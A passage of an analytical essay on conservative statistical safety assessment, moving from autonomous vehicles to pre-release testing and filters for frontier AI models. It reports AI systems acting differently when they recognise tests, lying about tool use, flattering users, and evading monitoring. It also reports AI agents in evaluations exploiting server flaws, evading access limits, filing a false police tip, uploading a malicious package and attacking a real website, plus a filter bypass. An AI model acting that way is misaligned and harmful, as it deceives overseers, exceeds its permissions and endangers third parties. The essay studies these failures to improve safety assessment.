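where E averages over whatever the assessor might believe about faulty systems. We want the smallest possible R. Since E(s²) is never less than E(s)², R is smallest for any given E(s) when s has a single value. The worst prior therefore has just two points, a perfect system and one particular faulty one. Setting the derivative of R with respect to s to zero gives

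s = √θ / (1 + √θ) and R = 2√θ / (1 + √θ)

For θ = 0.9, s is 0.49 and R is 0.974, so one period without failure cuts the worst-case risk of failure in the next period from 10% to 2.6%. For θ = 0.5, that risk falls from 50% to 17%.

The faulty system that poses the most risk in the next period is one that survives a period about half the time. A system that fails more often would probably have failed already, and one that fails less often is less likely to fail next. An assessor can therefore easily choose a prior that only seems cautious. For example, assuming that any faulty system fails on its first task is as pessimistic as possible before operation, but after one success the assessor must conclude that the system is perfect.

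θ is the conservatism parameter here, and a lower value is more cautious. A clean record can't show that θ was too high, because many faulty systems also produce clean records.

### Expanding a fleet on its own record

Bishop and colleagues use this result to plan how a fleet can grow through confidence bootstrapping, in which each stretch of safe operation justifies further operation. If the fleet has completed an amount of operation T without a mishap, the assessor can be confident about a further kT, where k depends on θ and the required confidence. Bishop and colleagues list the θ needed for 95% confidence:

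| Further operation, as a multiple of past operation | θ needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.95 |

With θ = 0.92, two months of safe operation by a fixed fleet justify ten more. A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so after a time t of safe operation, the allowance lasts for a further time h, where (t + h)² = (k + 1)t². For k = 5, h is 1.45t, so one year of safe operation justifies about a year and a half more.

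The assessor can therefore calculate in advance how faster production would shorten the period the company can be confident about. In one example, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, and the period drops to 10 months when production starts. If the company adds only three a month for the first year, the period never falls below 15.4 months. The goal of this calculation is to have no harm, whereas a harm budget allows some.

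As in any staged rollout, slow growth limits how many failures can follow the first one. It doesn't make a faulty type of vehicle less likely to fail in its first million kilometres. Bootstrapping also can't justify the first kilometre, because it allows future operation only as a multiple of past operation, which is zero at the start. Bishop and colleagues give an example in which a company requires 90% confidence of no mishap and has 80% prior confidence in its cars. After one car has driven safely for a month, the company can run three cars for the next month. But it had only 80% confidence when it started the first month, which didn't meet its requirement.

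Bishop and colleagues consider it reasonable to believe that a self-moving crane in a factory will never cause a mishap, but not to believe this of a car sold to millions of people. For the car, an assessor might instead believe that the risk is at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. This is close enough to zero for a test fleet's first million kilometres, because it adds only a 1% risk of an accident over that distance. Over 100 million kilometres, the same rate would give a 63% chance of at least one accident, so the company would need new evidence to support a stronger belief.

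### What can support the first belief

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two arguments for a high θ. The first is a track record of similar products, built by the same organisation with the same process, that proved to be free of faults. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues develop this argument in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*. If nine earlier systems and a new one are exchangeable, the chance that the new one is the only faulty system of the ten is at most 1 in 10. But nobody can know that the earlier nine were fault-free, only that they passed close scrutiny and ran for a long time without failing. As with the chatbot company's past filter launches, a track record also doesn't help with the first system of its kind.

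The second argument relies on verification. If engineers know roughly how many faults such a product has before checking and what share of them the checks catch, they can estimate the chance that none remain. This works best for simple components. A monitor that brakes when the car approaches a fixed obstacle too quickly is far easier to verify than the neural network that drives the car. But such a monitor can't handle every complicated traffic situation, so even a perfect one doesn't make the whole car fault-free.

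Expert judgement is a weaker basis for inferring future safety. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do. Few software experts get such feedback on very rare failures. Bishop and colleagues give two examples of carefully developed systems that were much worse than their developers believed. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

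Developers can also run a new component in *shadow mode*, where it processes real traffic but doesn't control the vehicle. This provides evidence from real use before anyone is at risk, as machine grading of the hospital chatbot's unreleased answers could. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) warn in *CUBICS* that one overall failure rate can hide a weakness in certain conditions, such as heavy rain, just as the chatbot filter's overall miss rate hid its poor performance on requests in other languages. Their method keeps a separate estimate, with its own uncertainty, for each combination of conditions, so engineers can see where they lack evidence.

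Shadow mode can't directly show how other drivers would have reacted to the new system's actions. Engineers have to simulate those reactions, and the simulation may be wrong.

### Less tidy evidence

The simplest form of conservative Bayesian inference also stops being useful after a single failure. The failure rules out a perfect system, and because the assessor has stated no belief about faulty ones, the worst-case chance of future survival drops to zero.

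*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves a more general version. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into ranges and assigns each a probability. A formula then gives the worst prior for any number of successes and failures.

Using an ordinary prior can mean assuming a lot without evidence. Suppose an assessor wants 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 tasks correctly. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, this takes 4,602 successes in a row. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, and assumes the worst within each range, it takes 46,861. The difference of more than 42,000 successful tests comes from the exact shape of the uniform prior, which the assessor may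 have had no reason to believe.

If one task fails, the worst-case method requires 52,320 tasks in total. But 99% confidence can be restored only if the assessor's ranges of failure rates are narrow enough. The worst-case prior puts all the probability of the best range at a failure rate of zero, which the failure has ruled out, and all the probability of the second-best range at its upper edge. If that edge is above about 2.2 failures per 10,000 tasks, no number of later successes can restore 99% confidence.

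The records may also lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, also by Salako and Muhammad, considers a safety monitor that can either intervene unnecessarily or fail to intervene when it should. Its log might record a failure but not which kind it was. This missing detail makes no difference to the amount of evidence needed if there are no failures, but a large difference after one failure.

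In one example, a monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who ignores the kind of failure needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. One who considers it needs about 10 trillion, or about 32,000 years of driving at ten decisions a second. If the assessor thinks a good monitor might never make one of the two kinds of error, no number of further correct decisions is enough. Ignoring the kind of failure therefore makes the conclusion too optimistic, even with a method designed to be cautious.

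All these calculations assume that tasks are independent, but driving conditions tend to persist. Salako and Muhammad also calculate the worst case for an assessor who has some doubt about independence. In that case, confidence in the system's safety rises at first as the failure-free record grows, but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long record starts to look like a long stretch of easy conditions, which a dangerous system could also survive. More of the same driving can't resolve that doubt, so the assessor would need evidence from varied conditions.

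### When the system or its surroundings change

A car that has been safe in winter may have a different failure rate in summer. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) look for a middle course between counting all the winter evidence and discarding it. In their example, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The aim is to show that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

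They report that after 200 safe summer scenarios, worst-case confidence is 0.844 without winter evidence and 0.899 with 1,000 safe winter scenarios. They estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and find that further winter driving adds little confidence.

These figures appear to be too high. Suppose the summer failure rate has an 80% chance of being exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 20% chance of being just above 1 in 1,000. This prior fits all the stated beliefs and gives a confidence of 0.827 without winter evidence. Another prior that fits them gives 0.847 with the 1,000 winter scenarios. Winter evidence may therefore be worth even less than Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest. Its value is also limited because safe driving in winter can't remove the 10% chance that summer is more dangerous.

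They leave software updates to future work, although updates are the more common problem for AI systems. *Certified Control* (2021) takes the strict view that a change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier driving. On that view, a company that updates its cars every month can never count more than a month of driving as evidence.

Bishop and colleagues let the company keep counting its earlier driving record after an update if it can show convincingly that the update doesn't make the car less safe. Any doubt about this lowers the bound on the chance of survival. Suppose the record gives a 97.4% chance of surviving the next period, and the company is 95% sure that the update is harmless. The chance of survival is then at least 92.4%. If the company makes 12 updates like this a year, and their risks are independent, the chance that all of them are harmless is only 54%.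 To be 95% sure about the whole year, it would have to be 99.6% sure about each update. That confidence would have to come from testing and analysis, since the updated car has no driving record yet.

After a fault is fixed, the common idea of repeating the original test and ignoring earlier results can be less cautious than counting the failure and assuming that the fix changed nothing. Salako and Muhammad cite this 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright. With the uniform prior from the earlier example, counting one failure raises the total number of tasks required from 4,602 to 9,229. If the failure came early, the company would need about twice as many further successes as in a fresh test.

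A good record can also lead operators to reduce the safety margin that produced it. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes this as *practical drift*, using the example of an aircraft that steers itself along the runway while taxiing. To get more aircraft through, operators might let it stray further from the centreline, or wait longer before switching off a faulty steering system. If no accident follows, they may relax the limits again. The record so far can seem to justify each change, but it came from operation under stricter limits, so it can't show that the new limits are safe.

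## Tests and releases of frontier AI models

A new AI model has no operating record on the day of its release, so its developer has to rely on tests. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), test results help the company decide whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards it needs. Relying on tests is hardest for *frontier models*, the most capable of their time, because they can do things that no earlier model could. Tests can replace deployment data only if the model behaves the same way in testing and in deployment.

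### Tests that models recognise

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the cases it treats as real, and never in the cases it treats as a test. If it recognises 90% of test cases, the developer will measure a rate of 0.2%. If it also mistakes 5% of real use for a test, its rate in real use is 1.9%, more than nine times as high. If it recognises every test, the developer will measure a rate of zero, however many test cases it runs.

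Models recognise many tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classified as tests at least 98.9% of runs from each of six groups of standard tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, made many of the tests easy to recognize.

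Both studies asked the model directly, and Li and colleagues treat its answers as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. It mentioned an alignment test in 26.8% of runs that tested for scheming, meaning secretly working against its developer, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between tests and deployment in all six of the open-weight models it examined. Anthropic looks for such signs in its own models, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) critiques the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of that model's audit transcripts, internal readouts suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with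 32–36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how those choices changed, so a reader can't tell whether the measured rate of misbehaviour is too low or too high.

Tests can overestimate how often a model will behave unsafely in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in long agent tasks that involved a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six behaved safely less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect explanations moved its success rate in opposite directions. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real use.

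A developer can't correct for test recognition by adding a fixed margin to every result, because the size and direction of the error depend on what the model infers each test is about.

### Replaying real conversations

One alternative is to build the test from real conversations. OpenAI published evaluations of this kind in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues describe a fuller version. They take users' conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated grader checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in use. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real conversations.

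Importance weighting, by contrast, reuses the old model's answers and becomes unreliable if the new model would give very different ones. Here the new model writes its own answers, so they need not resemble the old model's. But no user reacts to these answers, so a grader has to recognise the harm from the text alone.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

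| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the method at its best. GPT-5.4 lied about its use of tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the replay predicted this almost exactly. The last row is the worst failure. In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. The replay predicted a sharp fall, and the real rate was 21 times the forecast. (The team fixed these forecasts after the release, but before anyone on it had looked at the outcomes.)

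The replay was much better than OpenAI's deliberately difficult test prompts at predicting which way a rate would move. In the 13 cases of forbidden content where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay got the direction right 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. The replay also beat the simple guess that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better than that guess's.

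For a safety margin, the direction of the errors matters more than their average size. Twelve of the 20 forecasts were too low, including all five that missed by more than a factor of two. A developer could allow for this by multiplying every forecast by a fixed number. In the replay for GPT-5.2, the largest underestimate of forbidden content was about fourfold. If OpenAI had therefore multiplied its GPT-5.4 forecasts by four, they would have been high enough in every category except calculator hacking.

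That factor of four is based on data from an earlier deployment, so it assumes that one release is much like the next. There is some reason for optimism, because Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

Replays provide little evidence about very rare failures. A catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Old conversations also lack requests that people will make only once a model can fulfil them.

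Outside researchers can use the method too, although less accurately. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was 2.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for OpenAI's own recent data.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

If a model gives no harmful answer in 1,000 tests, we can conclude from the 3/n rule only that the rate of harmful answers is probably below 0.3%. A product that answers a billion questions a day could still do a lot of harm at that rate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same 1,000 prompts by measuring how close each one came to producing harm.

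A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that it refused once might produce instructions for a poison one time in 1,000. Jones and colleagues call the chance of such a harmful answer the prompt's *elicitation probability*. They estimate it by sampling many answers, or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful sentence.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of record highs, suggests that for large n

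−ln(−ln Q(n)) = c + d·ln n

for some constants c and d. This is a straight line on a suitable graph. The method fits it to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test and extends it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

Suppose Q is 1 in 10,000 at n = 100, and 1 in 1,000 at n = 1,000. Then −ln Q fell from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75, and the line implies the same factor for each further tenfold increase in n. At n = 100,000, −ln Q is 3.89 and Q is about 1 in 49. So the developer should expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to succeed about one time in 49, although no prompt in the test succeeded more than about one time in 1,000.

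A harmful answer can become likely over many prompts even if no single prompt is very dangerous. If a million different prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

To check the forecasts, the team had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to predict how dangerous the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

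The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of these forecasts probably mistook one tiny probability for another, because the average absolute error was below two percentage points. Still, a developer would need a very large margin to cover the bad cases. Jones and colleagues note that using only ten prompts makes the forecast sensitive to which prompts are in the test.

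They also assume that test prompts and real ones come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt. As with conformal calibration, a new way of disguising attacks breaks the guarantee. The method reduces how much deployment data a developer needs, but the data must still resemble real use. Jones and colleagues suggest also applying it during deployment, to estimate how much longer a release can continue at low risk.

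### When a test reaches the real world

For an agent that browses the web, the most realistic test uses real websites. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

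Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this case with others from tests and staff use. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, got around access tokens and fees to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

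The suspension makes sense even if no one was hurt. The tests exposed people who had never agreed to use the product, and the company took months to notify one of them. If a test is meant to measure how a model behaves on real websites, the developer can't know in advance that the test is safe, so the circular argument applies to the test too.

More serious incidents had come to light in July. In some hacking exercises, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The tests ran without the released products' safeguards because they were meant to measure what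 the models could do. Each run was therefore more dangerous than ordinary use, although far fewer people were exposed than in a public release.

The false instructions only partly explain this. When Anthropic later edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm.

Cutting off the internet makes a test safer but also less realistic, and probably easier to recognise as a test. There are ways to restore some of the realism. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter that blocks attempts to escape from a test environment before they run. Williams and colleagues simulate the outside world. They replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, with a second model inventing the result of each command. A judge asked to pick the real session from a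 pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past results and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### GPT-4o and Mythos Preview

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because it was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. OpenAI later said that its usual tests had looked good and that users in a small A/B test had liked the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead.

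This failure doesn't fit the third premise of the circular argument, that only deployment reveals the facts. OpenAI could have measured flattery before the launch using conversations it already had, but it did not count flattery as a harm. The A/B test even favored the more flattering model, because people tend to like being flattered.

A replay would have reproduced the flattering answers, but a grader finds only the faults its instructions describe. Williams and colleagues therefore also run an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour. Their evidence that it works is one case, a retrospective search on GPT-5.1 that found calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model.

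Developers often write a test for a failure only after it has happened. OpenAI paused the internal use of a model for long-running tasks after several incidents, and built new tests from them. It found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. Staff were the first stage of this rollout, so the test data came from their use of the model.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, citing a leap in hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

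A restricted release is a staged rollout in which the developer picks the first users for their trustworthiness. This lowers the risk, but these users don't represent the people who will attack the model later. Anthropic's restricted release gave it time to build filters, and perhaps evidence about accidents, but much less evidence about deliberate misuse.

The published accident rates also need care. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, lists destructive behaviour in 18–25% of coding tests in which evaluators had already written the beginning of the model's response. Anthropic's monitoring found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs). These rates are not interchangeable, because the first measures what happens once things have started to go wrong, while the second measures how often one particular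 problem occurs at all.

The unit also matters. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% of them. If a session has 200 completions and each has an independent 0.01% chance of a violation, about 2% of sessions will also contain a violation. This comparison is only an illustration, because the two studies covered different behaviours and Zhang did not study Mythos Preview. If a developer set a limit of 0.01% without stating the unit, the limit could be very strict or fairly loose.

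### Moving a filter's threshold after launch

On 9 June 2026, two months after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to trusted partners, but comes with filters that pass risky requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic's earlier filters had blocked much less. In early 2025, it reported that a prototype filter against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The filter also cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) cites early company data showing that over 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without a switch to the weaker model. That leaves up to 5% that did switch, a limit many times the earlier figure.

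The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because Fable 5's filters cover more subjects, a session can include many requests, and some of the switches were correct. But the difference is consistent with Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which says the company made the safety margin "much larger than in any prior launch".

Within days, researchers at Amazon tested the margin by finding a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on both models. The controls required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

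Anthropic argues that the margin worked because the bypass reached only borderline requests, not the dangerous ones beyond them. Its evidence is that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. This is a good argument for having a margin, but it relies on knowing where dangerous requests begin, which is partly a judgement. Anthropic and the government initially responded very differently to the same report.

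Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It had tightened one filter after a reported miss, and in August it loosened the biology filter after months of complaints. The online update rule would make similar adjustments, but it aims for a target rate of harm, and Anthropic's announcements give no such target.

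Much less data exists on harmful requests that filters miss than on harmless requests they block. The August announcement reports that blocked biology queries fell by about 85%, but on misses it says only that the new filter "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content. Without the miss rate, readers can't tell whether the filter became better at telling requests apart or merely more permissive, since either change could produce the 85% fall.

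The figure of over 99% implies a kind of miss rate, under 1%, but only for one known technique. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic replies that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

After launch, the company learns about other misses from outside researchers, from a programme that invites them to report bypasses, and from reviewing past patterns of misuse. These sources provide examples of failure, which the company can rank by severity, as it has proposed to do with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It can't calculate a failure rate from these examples because nobody knows how many successful attacks went unreported.

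Users' knowledge of a filter also affects how large its margin has to be. Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards against some requests about building frontier language models. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic as explaining that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. Within days, Anthropic called hiding the safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and made them visible. A developer could narrow a margin by hiding a safeguard from users, but this would reduce their trust.

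### Margins in written policies

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set an explicit numerical margin. It measured training in *effective compute*, the computing power used, adjusted for better algorithms. The company would test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months. The tests were supposed to give a warning while the model was still a factor of six below the danger level.

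A model that narrowly passed one test could therefore have four times the effective compute by the next. That left a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 for everything else, such as tools and prompting methods invented between tests.

The arithmetic shows why the buffer had to be larger than the testing interval, but not why it was six instead of five or twenty. In 2023, nobody had a record of dangerous abilities emerging across a series of models that could be used to calibrate the buffer. The buffer works like LoSBO's slope bound, with compute in place of distance, and it fails in the same way if ability rises suddenly. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview arrived seven months ahead of the trend in one skill, which is a reason to doubt that the slope is steady.

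By 2025 Anthropic was also using a safety margin that it had not quantified. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May of that year, it turned on its stricter set of safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. This is sensible under uncertainty when the safeguards have few downsides, and these were supposed to cause refusals only on a very narrow set of topics. Fable 5's launch shows that the same policy can have significant downsides.

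Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, as well as a safety report with each new model. A fixed schedule is simpler than a measure of compute, but it doesn't limit how much a model can improve between reports. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would increase 3.2-fold in six months, well within the old buffer, but at a hundredfold a year it would increase tenfold in the same period.

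The reports also rely on evidence from past use. According to the news site SOFX, the report on Claude Opus 4.6 put the risk of catastrophe at "very low but not negligible". Much of the company's confidence came from the model's similarity to earlier ones that many people had used without signs of intentional misbehaviour. This is confidence bootstrapping without the calculation, and it too needs separate grounds for thinking that the new version is no worse. Those grounds are weakest when the new model is much more capable than the last.

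The safety margin in the EU's code of practice must allow for, among other things, uninformative tests and safeguards that people get around, and developers have started to publish numbers relevant to both. The fourfold underestimate in OpenAI's replays could support a margin for errors in estimated rates of misbehaviour, and the Amazon bypass gives at least one data point on how soon a new filter is bypassed. OpenAI could measure its errors only by comparing forecasts with real traffic, and the Amazon figure comes from a filter's first days in public use.

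The code also requires developers to monitor their models after release, so they can use data from each model to set the safety margin for the next. This helps with ordinary upgrades, but developers have no earlier release to learn from when a model is the first that can do something new and dangerous. The code specifies only an "appropriate" margin, so in that case they have to choose the number by judgement.
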